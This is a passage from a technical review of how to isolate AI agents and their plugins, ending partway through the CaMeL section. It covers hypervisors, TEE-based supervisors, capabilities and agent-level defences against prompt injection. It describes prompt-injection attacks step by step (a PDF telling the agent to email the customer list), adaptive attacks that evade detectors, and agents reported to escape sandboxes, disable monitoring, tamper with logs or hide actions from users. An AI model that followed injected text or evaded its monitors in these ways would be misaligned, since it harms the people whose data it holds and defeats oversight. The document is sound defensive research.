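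A hostile guest controls the descriptors and the data, so the host program has to check each address and length and avoid double fetches. A hypervisor that emulates many kinds of disk, display and network card has many such programs, and each has to do these checks correctly.

MicroVMs give the guest fewer devices than conventional virtual machines do. Firecracker, which Amazon Web Services developed to run its customers' short programs, offers little more than a disk, a network card and a socket for talking to the host. Its developers specify a start-up time as low as 125 milliseconds before the guest runs its first program, and a memory overhead of less than 5 MiB per microVM, excluding the guest's own memory. A model usually takes seconds to choose its next step, so a support desk could start a new microVM for every PDF with little added delay, and the microVM would contain no earlier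 customer's document to steal.

The October 2026 escape shows a limit of this approach. Firecracker has a small device model, but it still depends on the host kernel to carry its network traffic, and that kernel is no smaller than before. The converter doesn't need a network card, so leaving the card out should close that escape route.

Guests can also leak data from the host without escaping. In September 2025, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed VMScape, a Spectre attack by a guest on the host program that emulates its devices. The two take turns running on the same processor, and some processors didn't fully separate their branch prediction records. A guest could plant predictions that the processor briefly followed while running the host program, leaving traces of the program's secrets in the cache.

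In a demonstration on an AMD Zen 4 processor, the attack read the memory of QEMU, a widely used device emulator, at 32 bytes per second. At that rate, an attacker who has found a 32-byte encryption key can read it in one second. The weakness affected several generations of AMD processor and an older Intel design. Linux developers fixed it by clearing the prediction records after a guest runs and before the host program resumes.

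VMScape worked without a mistake in the second translation table or a bug in a device. Like the Spectre attacks on SFI, it is more useful to someone who writes a hostile plugin than to a customer who sends in a malformed PDF. Running the plugin on a separate physical machine would remove the shared processor, but few operators would buy a machine just to convert PDFs.

### Putting the guard in a trusted execution environment

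Trusted execution environments (TEEs) were designed for a different threat, that the owner of a computer might spy on the programs of people who rent it. In a confidential virtual machine, the processor prevents the host's kernel and hypervisor from reading the guest's memory. In Arm's version, a small piece of trusted firmware takes over the second translation table. The processor can also produce an attestation, a signed statement containing a hash of the software the machine started with, so a customer can check that software remotely.

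A plugin sandbox has to protect everyone else from the program inside. Putting a hostile converter in a trusted execution environment (TEE) would hide its activities from the operator, who wants to see them. A TEE becomes useful when it protects the program that enforces the sandbox's rules.

*Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach in response to incidents in which agents escaped from their sandboxes, disabled monitoring and tampered with logs. The paper points out that in a typical sandbox, a supervisor program checks the agent's requests but relies on host software to isolate it from the agent. Putting both in one confidential virtual machine protects them from the host but still leaves the supervisor exposed to the agent.

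Airlock uses two confidential virtual machines. The agent, its tools and its plugins run in the workload machine, which has no usable network card or disk of its own. It can reach the outside only through a socket and a file system, both served by the second machine, called the Airlock machine. The firmware lets the two machines share a region of memory that the host can't read, and it prevents the workload machine from sharing memory with anything else.

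When the agent opens a network connection, the request goes to the supervisor in the Airlock machine. The supervisor checks the destination against the user's policy and, if it is allowed, makes the connection itself. The agent holds only fake credentials, which the supervisor replaces with the real ones in requests to approved services. File requests go through a similar check.

These actions are logged to an append-only ledger outside the device. Each new encrypted web connection must wait until the ledger has recorded it. If an attacker later takes over the Airlock machine, the older entries survive, but nobody can trust the new ones.

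An attacker could use the malformed PDF described earlier to take over the converter, escape its container and then take over the workload machine's kernel. On an ordinary host, the attacker could then switch off the supervisor and read the mail password. In Airlock, the attacker would control a machine that can only send requests and does not hold the password.

### Airlock's assumptions and costs

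Abdollahi and colleagues assume an attacker who may control the agent from the start, run any code in the workload machine's kernel, and have the help of a malicious host. They trust the processor, its firmware and all the software in the Airlock machine, including a full Linux kernel. This trusted computing base is large, although the workload can reach it only through a narrow interface.

The code behind that interface needs care because Airlock's new file server of about 2,200 lines must keep every path inside the folder it exports, even when the folder contains links that lead elsewhere. Wasmtime's developers made mistakes in this kind of code. Both programs are written in Rust, which doesn't prevent a program from opening the wrong file.

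The guarantees exclude physical attacks, denial of service, and misuse of services that the policy permits. The support desk's second PDF, which contains an instruction to email the customer list, falls under the last exclusion. If the policy allows the mail server, the email goes out. Airlock reduces but does not eliminate covert channels, through which the agent and a cooperating host could exchange data. For example, the workload can still encode messages in the timing of its requests.

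Abdollahi and colleagues built their prototype before any processor with the necessary Arm features was on sale. They used an emulator to check that it worked, then measured its speed on a development board that imitates the missing features in software, so the speed figures are estimates of how real hardware would perform.

| Measurement | Comparison | Airlock |
|---|---|---|
| Signal between two confidential machines and back, median | 38.5 µs, through the host | 9.9 µs |
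| 64-byte message and reply, median | 35.3 µs, within one machine | 30.9 µs |
| 256 KB message and reply, median | 171.8 µs, within one machine | 374.5 µs |
| Local work per agent task, mean | 15.5 s, within one machine | 20.7 s |
| Whole agent task, mean | 85.7 s, within one machine | 91.4 s |

The large improvement in signalling is measured against a slower way of connecting two confidential machines. Compared with keeping everything in one machine, Airlock lowered socket throughput by 51 to 70 per cent. Even at the lowest speed measured, 4.1 gigabits per second, a 5-megabyte PDF would transfer in about a hundredth of a second. Most file operations slowed by no more than 14 per cent, but small writes that had to reach the disk before the program continued took 2.5 times as long.

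The figures for whole tasks come from 12 tasks with six runs each, and they are noisy because the agent doesn't take the same steps every time. Tasks that mainly used the disk finished 4 per cent sooner under Airlock, apparently because the agent happened to take fewer steps. Waiting for the model accounted for over 70 per cent of the time in both arrangements, so a 33 per cent increase in local work lengthened the whole task by only 7 per cent. Turning on the log added another 4 per cent.

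These tests measured speed. The argument that Airlock is secure is based on an analysis of its design, and will be easier to judge once outsiders can attack Airlock on real hardware.

### KNOX

*KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) instead uses a TEE to let regulators test a company's agent without seeing the model's weights or trusting the company to report the results accurately. It runs on currently available hardware, using Intel's confidential virtual machines and an NVIDIA H100 graphics processor.

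A planner model reads the user's request before the agent sees any outside text. It writes an ordered list of the tool calls it expects, with their arguments. A second model then does the work, and a monitor compares each call it proposes with the next one on the list. The monitor allows the call only if

    H(proposed call) = H(expected call)

where H is a cryptographic hash, so a change to the tool or to any argument blocks it. The monitor records each decision, and the processor signs a summary that regulators can check later.

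In tests with injected instructions, the monitor blocked every tool call that departed from the plan and allowed every call that followed it. The tools were functions that returned placeholder answers, so the results cover misuse of uncompromised tools but not hijacked ones. A separate check uses a language model to assess compliance with privacy law. It was less reliable, blocking between 81.8 and 100 per cent of the forbidden disclosures, depending on the model.

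Duddu and colleagues also tried 100 unauthorised system calls. The monitor alone stopped only 74 of them, because it can't detect calls that a tool makes while running. Linux's kernel filters, which KNOX sets up afresh for each request, stopped the rest. A hijacked converter would make its calls while running, so KNOX depends on the same kernel filters as a container to block them.

KNOX runs its monitor, its planner and the model that does the work in one confidential virtual machine, a layout that Abdollahi and colleagues reject for Airlock. An attacker who exploited a bug in the machine's kernel could reach the monitor, and the attestation would still show that the correct software had started. Duddu and colleagues mostly set this danger aside by assuming that the attacker can only alter outside sources, such as a web page or a customer's PDF. But a crafted PDF is one of those sources,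 and it can hijack a converter that has an exploitable bug.

KNOX addresses the misuse that Airlock excludes. If the user asks only for a PDF to be converted, the plan doesn't include sending an email, so the monitor blocks the attempt to send the customer list. But this makes the agent rigid. It is hard to see how a planner could list the exact text of a reply that depends on a PDF nobody has read yet. Duddu and colleagues accept that the monitor may block harmless actions, because a regulator is testing the agent and doesn't need it to finish the job.

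KNOX adds less than 1 per cent to the running time, on top of the TEE's own overhead, which was below 7 per cent in earlier benchmarks. It doesn't eliminate side channels, and its threat model excludes attackers with physical access to the machine. Duddu and colleagues acknowledge recent attacks that read secrets from TEEs by inserting hardware between the processor and its memory, and say KNOX's guarantees will apply once manufacturers have defences against them.

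### No common test

An operator choosing among these designs will find plenty of speed measurements. The ERIM experiments compared several kinds of isolation on one web server. In *Limitations and Opportunities of Modern Hardware Isolation Mechanisms*, Chen, Li and colleagues consider protection keys alongside newer Arm processor features, including Morello, an experimental design that implements capabilities in hardware.

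Comparisons of security are much scarcer. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reviews 39 papers, including five on isolation and six on access control and capabilities. Each isolation paper reports how well its design withstood an attacker defined in that same paper. None of the 11 papers compares an isolation design with an access-control design on a shared benchmark, so readers can't tell which would stop more attacks or whether the two work better together. None of the five isolation papers, as Rashidi describes them, tests protection keys, microVMs or TEEs.

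Rashidi names SandboxEscapeBench as one of the two closest things to a shared benchmark. Its tasks contain planted weaknesses specific to containers, so it would need changes before it could rank a container against Firecracker or Airlock. Planting a different weakness in each system would mostly measure how hard the chosen weaknesses were to exploit. A fairer test would put the same vulnerable converter behind every boundary, leave the boundaries as their developers ship them, and give each attacker the same control of the converter, the same budget and the same secret to steal.

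## What do capabilities change, in hardware and in software?

The attacks on memory protection keys made the kernel a confused deputy, a program tricked into misusing its own rights. The term comes from an article that describes how a compiler destroyed a company's billing records and proposes capabilities as the remedy.

### The compiler and the billing file

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also recorded which language features people used, in a statistics file in its own directory. The operators had therefore given it the right to write to any file in that directory, which also held the billing records. One user named the billing file as the place for the debugging output. Because the compiler had the right to write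 to that file, the operating system let it overwrite the records.

The compiler had two sets of rights, one from the user who ran it and one from the operators who installed it. It could not specify which set the operating system should apply.

An access control list, which is attached to a file and records who may use it and how, has the same weakness. A strict list would have protected the billing records, since the compiler never needed to write to them. But the list on the statistics file has to include the compiler, so a user could still have overwritten the statistics by naming that file.

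Hardy rejects having the compiler check file names, because users had good reasons to send output to other directories and the set of sensitive files kept changing. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose between its two sets of rights. Some programs soon needed more than two sets, and rights to things other than files worked differently.

With capabilities, the operators would give the compiler a capability for the statistics file, and the user would supply another for the debugging output. Each one identifies a file and grants the right to write to it. A user who has no capability for the billing file cannot pass one to the compiler.

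This works only if the caller passes the access right together with the file name. If the user could still send a file name as text, and the compiler looked up the file with its own rights, the same attack would succeed.

*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) explains why access lists can't meet this condition. Under access lists, a program needs a separate way to refer to a file, such as a path, and anyone can write down a path without having any right to the file. This difference is missing from the table people often use to picture access rights, which has a row for each program or user and a column for each file. An access list stores a column and a program's set of capabilities stores a row, so the two seem to hold the same information. In practice, access lists also assign rights to whole user accounts, whereas each running copy of a program can hold its own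 capabilities, so a plugin need not get all the rights of the user who installed it.

### Pointers that carry their own limits

An ordinary pointer is a number that identifies a location in memory but carries no right to use it. Any code in a process can use any number that refers to accessible memory. CHERI, a set of processor extensions that the University of Cambridge and SRI International began developing in 2010, turns pointers into capabilities. On a 64-bit processor, each capability takes up 128 bits and holds an address, the bounds of the memory it can access, and permissions such as read, write or execute. One additional bit, the tag, marks the capability as valid.

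Programs can't set the tag themselves. If a program overwrites part of a capability with ordinary data, the processor clears the tag, and the result no longer works as a pointer. A program can make a new capability only from one it already has, and the new one can't have more rights:

    bounds(new) ⊆ bounds(old)
    permissions(new) ⊆ permissions(old)

Suppose the support desk's PDF converter sets aside 1,000 bytes for some data, but writes 5,000 because a malformed file gives that as the length. Under software fault isolation (SFI) or in WebAssembly (Wasm), the extra bytes overwrite the converter's other data, and the attacker may gain control of the converter inside its sandbox. Under CHERI, the pointer carries a bound of 1,000 bytes, so the processor raises a fault at the first byte past the end, and the converter crashes before the attacker can exploit the overflow.

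CHERI can also build compartments inside one process. A compartment is a piece of code that starts with a few capabilities and can access only what those lead to. The runtime could give the converter capabilities for its own code, its working memory, the PDF and an output buffer. The agent's credentials would be in the same address space, but the converter couldn't make a pointer to them by guessing their address. To call the runtime, the converter would jump to a sealed capability, which starts the runtime's code at a fixed entry point. The converter can hold the sealed capability but can't alter it or read through it.

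The kernel in CheriBSD, a version of the FreeBSD operating system for CHERI processors, can follow the same rule by using the capability that a program supplied to fill that program's buffer. This prevents the attacks used against protection keys, which tricked the kernel into writing to memory that the program itself could not write to.

Microsoft's security researchers estimated in 2020 that CHERI, combined with other protections, would have stopped at least two-thirds of the memory-safety flaws reported to the company in 2019. The estimate comes from analysing past bugs, so it doesn't measure how well attackers would do against a finished system.

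Reused memory is harder to protect because an old capability keeps its tag and bounds after the program frees the memory. Software has to find and revoke that capability before the memory goes to a new owner. CHERI also can't help if the runtime gives the converter a capability for all of the runtime's memory, including credentials, or if the email plugin correctly sends a message it should never have received. Its basic rules don't rule out Spectre attacks either.

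The tags take up one bit for every 128 bits of memory, or about 0.8 per cent, but doubling the size of pointers adds more overhead in programs that use many of them. Developers have to recompile their programs and sometimes edit code that treats pointers as ordinary numbers.

Availability is a bigger obstacle for anyone who runs agents. Arm first shipped its Morello boards in 2022, for research, and didn't offer them as a commercial product. Sonata, a development board from a project led by the non-profit lowRISC, went on sale in 2024, but it runs a small 32-bit processor meant for embedded devices. Codasip announced a 64-bit design in 2023, which it licenses to chipmakers. None of these can replace the server that runs a support desk.

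### Files and directories as handles

Ordinary operating systems already have something close to a capability. When a program opens a file on a Unix-like system, the kernel returns a file descriptor, a small number that refers to an entry in a table the kernel keeps for that process. University of Texas lecture slides that share Hardy's title, *The Confused Deputy*, use descriptors to fix his compiler. A launcher with few rights opens the debugging file and passes the descriptor to the compiler. The compiler can't access another file by guessing a different number.

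An ordinary process can open by name any file its user can access. Capsicum, which FreeBSD includes, prevents this with a "capability mode" in which the kernel refuses requests that rely on global names, such as full file paths or network addresses. A process can't leave this mode once it enters, but it can keep using the file descriptors it already holds. A developer can restrict each descriptor, for instance to reading only. A descriptor for a directory lets the process open files under that directory. Capsicum's designers reported in 2010 that they had confined the Chromium browser with about 100 lines of code.

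The WebAssembly System Interface (WASI) applies the same pattern to Wasm modules. The host opens certain directories in advance and gives the module a handle for each. To open a file, the module supplies one of those handles and a path relative to it. The runtime must reject any path that leads outside the directory, including through a link. Flaws in Wasmtime's file handling show that a runtime can fail to do this.

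Object-capability languages apply the idea within a program. One object can use another only if it holds a reference to it, and code can't turn a number or a piece of text into a reference. Miller and colleagues explain how this limits the spread of rights. If Alice, Bob and Carol are objects, Alice can give Bob access to Carol by sending him her reference to Carol, but only if she also has a reference to Bob. A developer can therefore isolate a plugin by making sure that no chain of references connects it to the things it shouldn't access.

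Miller and colleagues explain how to take a capability back, which people sometimes say is impossible. Alice gives Bob a reference to a forwarder, an object that passes his messages on to Carol. When Alice tells the forwarder to stop, Bob still holds his reference, but it no longer does anything. Any copies he has shared stop working too.

### One PDF, passed in two ways

Suppose the support desk runs its converter as an ordinary local server that takes a file path. The model reads a ticket and calls the converter with the attachment's path, and the converter opens the file with the user's rights. If injected text leads the model to supply the path of a confidential PDF instead, the converter opens that file and returns its contents, even if the converter has no bugs. This is the same problem as with Hardy's compiler, except that the compiler wrote to a file instead of reading one.

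In the second design, the runtime opens the attachment read-only and starts a new converter process with two file descriptors, one for the attachment and one for the output, and no file paths. It closes all other descriptors in that process and puts it in capability mode.

| What happens | Path and the user's rights | One read-only file handle |
|---|---|---|
| The model asks for a different file | The converter opens it if the user could | The converter has no way to open it |
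| A malformed PDF hijacks the converter | The attacker can read the user's files and private keys | The attacker can read only that PDF |
| The hijacked converter tries to contact an outside server | It can, if the user has network access | It has no network handle to use |
| The converter returns false text or an injected instruction | The model reads it | The model reads it |

The runtime must also avoid becoming a confused deputy. If it uses its own rights to open any path the model writes, injected text can still make the model select the confidential PDF. The runtime could instead number the attachments on the current ticket and let the model choose by number.

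Closing the other descriptors matters because any process that holds a descriptor can use it. Rashidi describes a 2024 flaw in runc, a program that starts containers, in which a leaked descriptor for a host directory let a malicious container access the host's files.

### Agent frameworks as deputies

Common agent frameworks can put a tool in the same position as Hardy's compiler. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) audited the public code of LangChain and its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Agent Toolkit from the payment company Stripe. All of them let developers choose which tools or actions the model can use. The paper calls this "capability gating", although a list of available tools isn't a capability in Hardy's sense.

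By default, none of the three checks whether the values in a call are authorised before running it. In a demonstration with a mock payment system, LangChain carried out a call that sent a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account. The account number was in a valid format, and nothing checked whose account it was.

Mellafe Zuvic's remedy, ScopeGate, checks the arguments against rules that the operator writes and the model can't change. It denied the payout call, all 48 prepared evasions, and all 29 unauthorised calls from an attacking model that received the reason for each refusal and tried again. The prepared evasions had exposed a bug in an earlier version, which accepted a payment amount that wasn't a number.

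ScopeGate works more like an access list than a capability system, and it suits a shop with a few known payout accounts. A support desk answers strangers, so it can't list every address in advance. Its runtime could instead give the model a reply handle that sends mail only to the customer who opened the current ticket. An instruction to email any other address would then fail. But if that customer is the attacker, the reply could still contain the customer list, so the support desk also has to control what data goes into the reply.

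### Checking an agent's program before it runs

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a compiler to control both actions and data. In its system, TACIT, the agent writes short Scala 3 programs instead of making individual tool calls. A capability, such as access to a file or a network connection, is an ordinary value in the program, and each function's type records which capabilities the function can use. The compiler rejects a program that uses a capability its types don't allow.

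TACIT puts sensitive text in a wrapper called `Classified`. The agent's program can process the text only by giving the wrapper a function that uses no capabilities:

    report.map(text => text.take(200))       accepted
    report.map(text => mail.send(text))      rejected

The first function shortens the text, and the result stays wrapped. The second uses the mail capability, so the compiler rejects it before anything runs. If the program prints wrapped text, the user sees the contents but the agent's model receives only a placeholder. When a task needs a summary, a separate trusted model can read the text and return a wrapped summary.

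TACIT can also limit how long a capability lasts. A program might get access to a folder for one block of code and try to return a function that would read the folder later. The function's type would have to include the expired capability, so the compiler rejects the code.

Odersky and colleagues tested two models on a software project containing secret files. They paired each of 12 ordinary tasks with ten prompt injections, and added five direct requests for secrets and six in which the user posed as a trusted authority. With the wrapper, neither model leaked anything in its 131 trials. Without it, MiniMax M2.5 leaked secrets in 11 trials and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in two. Both of Sonnet's leaks came when the user posed as a trusted authority, and it resisted every prompt injection and direct request.

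Agents performed about as well when they wrote typed programs as when they made ordinary tool calls. On simulated customer-service tasks, three models scored 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points higher with typed programs. On a set of real software bugs, MiniMax solved 41.7 per cent with typed programs and 43.3 per cent with ordinary tool calls.

These guarantees depend on the Scala compiler, TACIT's library and the runtime, any of which could have bugs. Scala's capability tracking is still experimental. A program could also leak a little information through how long it takes to process a secret. TACIT controls which external commands a program can run but can't check what those commands do, so Odersky and colleagues recommend adding a sandbox.

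### LACUNA

*LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to programs that call a model as they run. A developer leaves a gap in the program, describes the task and specifies the type of the result. When execution reaches the gap, the model writes code to fill it, and the compiler checks that code as if the developer had written it there. The code can use only the variables, tools and capabilities available at that point in the program. It can contain further gaps for the model to fill.

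In LACUNA, the compiler accepts or rejects each piece of code as a whole. Suppose the model writes one line that subtracts 50 from a balance and another that returns text where the program needs a number. An ordinary Python agent might subtract the money before reaching the error. LACUNA runs neither line and sends the compiler's error message back to the model, which can try again.

Zhao and colleagues tested LACUNA with AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in banking, office work, Slack messaging and travel, in which tool results contain prompt injections. The attacker succeeded in 7 of 949 trials with Gemini 2.5 Pro and in 1 of 949 with o4-mini. TACIT had allowed one success in the same 1,898 trials. The published comparison has no run without a defence, so it doesn't show how many of these attacks the models would have ignored anyway.

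LACUNA's agents completed between 43 and 71 per cent of the AgentDojo tasks, depending on the model and the type of task. On a separate set of 392 customer-service tasks, DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 76.0 per cent with LACUNA, while an agent that uses ordinary tool calls solved 90.0 per cent. Both figures come from a table by Zhao and colleagues, who nevertheless call LACUNA's result "on par" with the other agent's. A weaker model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, had 89 per cent of its code rejected on the telecoms tasks and rarely made progress.

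A few attacks can succeed because an injected model can still misuse the capabilities that the developer made available, although LACUNA restricts it to those. Code can also bypass the check entirely by starting outside programs or by using reflection, a way to find and call parts of a program by name. Scala has a "safe mode" that forbids both, and Zhao and colleagues recommend running agents in it.

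### Taking a right back

TACIT and LACUNA end a permission when a block of code finishes, but most agents choose one tool call at a time. They often keep a permission for the whole task, even if they needed it for only one step. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) presents PORTICO, a program between a coding agent and its tools that withdraws such permissions.

A task might begin with access to one source file and its tests. If the agent then needs to change a second file, it asks PORTICO for access. PORTICO checks the request against a contract written before the task began. If the contract allows it, PORTICO issues a handle valid only for that file, certain actions and the current step. When the tests pass, PORTICO cancels the handle and removes it from the agent's list of options. The agent can't keep the handle by claiming it is still working, because PORTICO relies on events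 it can observe, such as the result of a test that PORTICO itself launched.

To isolate the effect of cancelling handles, Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that granted the same rights at the same moments but never withdrew them. Both completed all ten runs. When the agent then tried to use an old handle, PORTICO blocked all ten attempts and the other version allowed all ten. In six further cases, the model received an injected instruction to reuse an old handle to change a file, alter version-control data or contact an outside server. PORTICO blocked all six actions, and the other version carried them all out. These tests confirm that cancellation works, but they don't measure how often real agents would try to use old rights.

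PORTICO makes some work harder. On 37 coding tasks, each run five times, agents succeeded 97 per cent of the time with a fixed list of permissions, 21 per cent with only the narrow starting permissions, and 87 per cent when PORTICO added temporary handles to those starting permissions. In a separate test on real software projects, agents completed 31 of 42 runs with PORTICO and all 42 when it never cancelled a handle. Some contracts withdrew access too early or gave the agent no way to get it back.

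PORTICO recorded no forbidden actions in the main tests, but the same contract both defined which actions were forbidden and blocked them, so the result can't show whether the contract was right. Cancelling a handle also doesn't erase what the agent has already read. If the support desk's agent has read the customer list, the customer list's contents stay in the message list after the handle expires.

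### Rights that follow the data

Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ChainCaps*, attach the restriction to the data itself. ChainCaps is a proxy, a program that passes messages between the agent and its plugins. It gives each piece of data a budget, which is the set of places the data may still go. When a tool combines several pieces of data, its output may go only where all of them were allowed to go:

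    B(y) = Pass(t) ∩ B(x₁) ∩ … ∩ B(xₖ)

Here x₁ to xₖ are the inputs, y is the output and B is a budget. The manifest describes tool t's permissions and sets Pass(t), the limit for anything the tool produces.

Suppose the support desk lets staff view the customer list but not email it, while text from the PDF may go to either place. If the model writes a summary using both, then

    {view} ∩ {view, email} = {view}

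and ChainCaps blocks an attempt to email the summary. The intersection can remove a destination but never add one. Each step therefore leaves the data with, at most, the destinations that all its sources had, however many tools it passes through. An operator can make an exception with a signed token that works once, for one specific request.

ChainCaps can't detect which words in the message list influenced the model's next output, so it treats everything the model has read as a possible influence. Once the agent has read the customer list, it may be unable to send even a harmless reply. In tests, ChainCaps wrongly blocked 45 per cent of difficult but legitimate tasks. Clearing the history of what the model had read between tasks reduced the figure to 20 per cent.

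Jiang and colleagues tested five models on 56 attacks and 26 legitimate tasks, running each three times with and without ChainCaps.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded without ChainCaps | Attacks that succeeded with ChainCaps |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 67.8% | 4.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.2% | 3.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.5% | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 53.6% | 2.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 53.0% | 0.0% |

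The agents still completed 96 to 100 per cent of the legitimate tasks in this set, and the proxy typically added 0.13 milliseconds to a tool call. Most of the attacks that got through hid data from the proxy, for example by writing a script that ran later or by passing data between commands in a shell.

The quality of the manifests made a large difference. In a separate test, ChainCaps blocked every attack with manifests written by experts, 90.9 per cent with manifests written from a checklist, and only 27.3 per cent with naive ones. With the naive manifests, the agent could also finish just half of the legitimate tasks. Rashidi found that none of the enforcement mechanisms in the survey of 39 papers deals with mistakes by the policy's writer.

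A hostile plugin is a more serious problem for ChainCaps, because it can do things that its manifest doesn't mention. If the PDF converter runs as an ordinary local server, its author can have it read the customer list and send it to an outside server. Only the request to convert a PDF and the returned text would pass through the proxy. PORTICO likewise controls only the calls that pass through it. Both systems need the plugin to run in a sandbox that blocks its direct access to files and the network.

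## If the plugin stays inside its sandbox, what harm can injected text still do?

Suppose the support desk runs both its plugins in such sandboxes. The PDF converter is a Wasm module inside a microVM and can only accept one file and return text. The email plugin has its own microVM and can connect only to the company's mail server. Neither plugin is malicious or has exploitable bugs. A customer then sends the well-formed PDF containing an instruction to email the customer list to an outside address.

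### The well-formed PDF, step by step

The agent can look up the customer list, because it needs to match tickets to accounts. The attack then runs as follows.

| What happens | Why no sandbox stops it |
|---|---|
| The converter returns the PDF's text, including the instruction | It used only its own memory and the file it received |
| The runtime adds the text to the message list | The text is valid and of normal length |
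| The model reads the instruction and follows it | The model runs outside both sandboxes |
| The model looks up the customer list | The agent has the right to read it |
| The model calls the email plugin with the list and the attacker's address | Both arguments are in the correct format |
| The email plugin sends the message | The operator allows it to use the mail server |

Memory isolation doesn't stop this attack. Software fault isolation (SFI), protection keys, virtual machines and CHERI stop code from using memory or services it has no right to use, but no code in this attack tries to do that. The agent is a confused deputy that uses the company's access rights to read the list for a stranger.

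Attacks of this kind have affected commercial products. *Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta et al., 2025) describes EchoLeak, a 2025 flaw in Microsoft Copilot through which text in an email could make Copilot send out sensitive data without any action by the user.

Injected text can cause harm other than theft by making an agent take harmful actions that resemble its normal work. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition with 41 scenarios of this kind. In one, an agent checking a user's inbox marks an email about a contract deadline as read and leaves it out of the summary. In another, a coding agent that is supposed to fix a bug adds a backdoor to the software. In 34 of the scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent's final reply concealed it from the user.

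### Why the model's own judgement is not a boundary

The attack fails if the model ignores the injected instruction, and current models often do. But a model's resistance varies with the wording of the text, which the attacker chooses, whereas a software fault isolation (SFI) verifier applies the same rules to every program, however it is written.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences. Two of these mainly target jailbreaks, where the user tries to make the model break its rules. Most of the 12 had originally reported attack success rates near zero, often against a fixed set of known attacks. The team adapted its attacks to each defence. In one method, a language model rewrites candidate injections, a program scores them by how the target responds, and the best ones go into the next round. The adapted attacks succeeded more than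 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences.

Every type of defence tested failed against attacks adapted to it. One defence marks which text is trusted, and another repeats the user's request after the outside text. Standard attacks succeeded as little as 1 per cent of the time against these two, but adapted attacks succeeded over 95 per cent of the time. Against a model trained to resist injections, adapting the attacks raised their success rate from 2 to 96 per cent. Adapted attacks also got past three of four separate detectors more than 90 per cent of the time, and past the fourth 71 per cent of the time.

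Some successful injections presented the harmful action as a routine step that the user's task required, so reminding the model of the task doesn't help against them. A detector strict enough to flag such text would also flag many legitimate messages.

These attackers had large computing budgets, and some could see a detector's confidence score, which a customer sending in a PDF could not see. But Nasr and colleagues also held a contest with more than 500 people, who had only limited feedback. The contestants collectively succeeded in every one of a selected set of scenarios, while the automated search succeeded in 69 per cent of them.

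Newer models resist injected text better. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models and succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the organiser, Gray Swan, has repeated the contest several times, most recently in August 2026.

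At a success rate of 0.5 per cent per attempt, 200 independent attempts would have about a 63 per cent chance of at least one success. In the contest, successes did rise roughly in line with attempts. Contestants saw the whole conversation and knew exactly which tool call they needed to cause, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the contest's success rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. But a support desk has to accept PDFs from anyone, so an attacker can try as many times as they like.

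Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks in a fixed test set without any added defence. They warn against treating this as immunity, because stronger attacks that adapt to the model might still succeed. Detectors may also fail against adaptive attacks, but Nasr and colleagues consider them a useful layer because they are easy to install and stop unsophisticated attacks.

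### IsolateGPT separates the plugins

*IsolateGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024) removes the message list that an agent's plugins normally share. It gives each plugin its own process, conversation history and language model instance, together called a spoke. A central program, the hub, receives the user's request, decides which plugins the request needs and starts their spokes.

Spokes can't contact each other directly. If the email spoke needs a file from cloud storage, it asks the hub for that function, and the hub replies with the format the request must follow. Ordinary code, with no language model in it, passes the messages along and drops any in the wrong format. The user has to approve the exchange. The hub also compares the request with its initial plan and adds a warning to the permission dialog if the request is unexpected.

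Wu and colleagues tried this with Gmail and Google Drive. A malicious email contained instructions to send out a confidential document from Drive and then delete the evidence. An agent with a shared message list followed them. In IsolateGPT, the instructions reached only the Gmail spoke's model, which couldn't get anything from Drive without the user's consent.

In another test, a ride-booking plugin told the model to add $10 to a competitor's fares. This worked in the shared agent but not in IsolateGPT, where the malicious plugin's instructions affected only its own spoke. In a case with no attacker, a flight-booking plugin asked vaguely for personal information, and the shared agent gave it the heart surgery history that the user had entered for a medical appointment. IsolateGPT asked the user for permission first.

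Wu and colleagues also ran 1,598 benchmark attacks on both the shared agent and IsolateGPT, using GPT-4. In the shared agent, 20.2 per cent succeeded. In IsolateGPT, 7.6 per cent led to a permission request, each with a warning. The outcome depends on whether the user heeds the warning, which the benchmark didn't measure.

IsolateGPT added less than 30 per cent to the baseline's running time for about three-quarters of the queries. Queries that needed several plugins took 65 seconds on average instead of 30, mainly because each spoke makes its own plan. In a sample of queries, IsolateGPT cost 1.85 times as much to run as the baseline. The two systems scored the same for correctness on tasks that used plugins.

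At the support desk, the converter's model would read the injected instruction but would have to request the email function from the hub. The hub would flag that request if the user had only asked to convert a PDF. But the desk's normal job is to read an attachment and email a reply, so the request would look expected. An agent that works unattended also has no user to ask.

Wu and colleagues' threat model for IsolateGPT excludes attacks that stay within one plugin. For example, text injected into an email might lead the email plugin's model to forward other messages from the same mailbox. The only obstacle would be IsolateGPT's general rule that the user must confirm irreversible actions, such as sending an email.

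### CaMeL separates planning from data

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, prevents the model that chooses the tool calls from reading any untrusted text, and it doesn't rely on a user to judge each exchange. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains the design. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes a program, in a restricted form of Python, that includes all the tool calls. A quarantined model, which can't call tools, summarises untrusted text or extracts facts from it. An interpreter runs the program and makes the calls.

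For a support ticket, the program might look like this:

    text  = convert(ticket.attachment)
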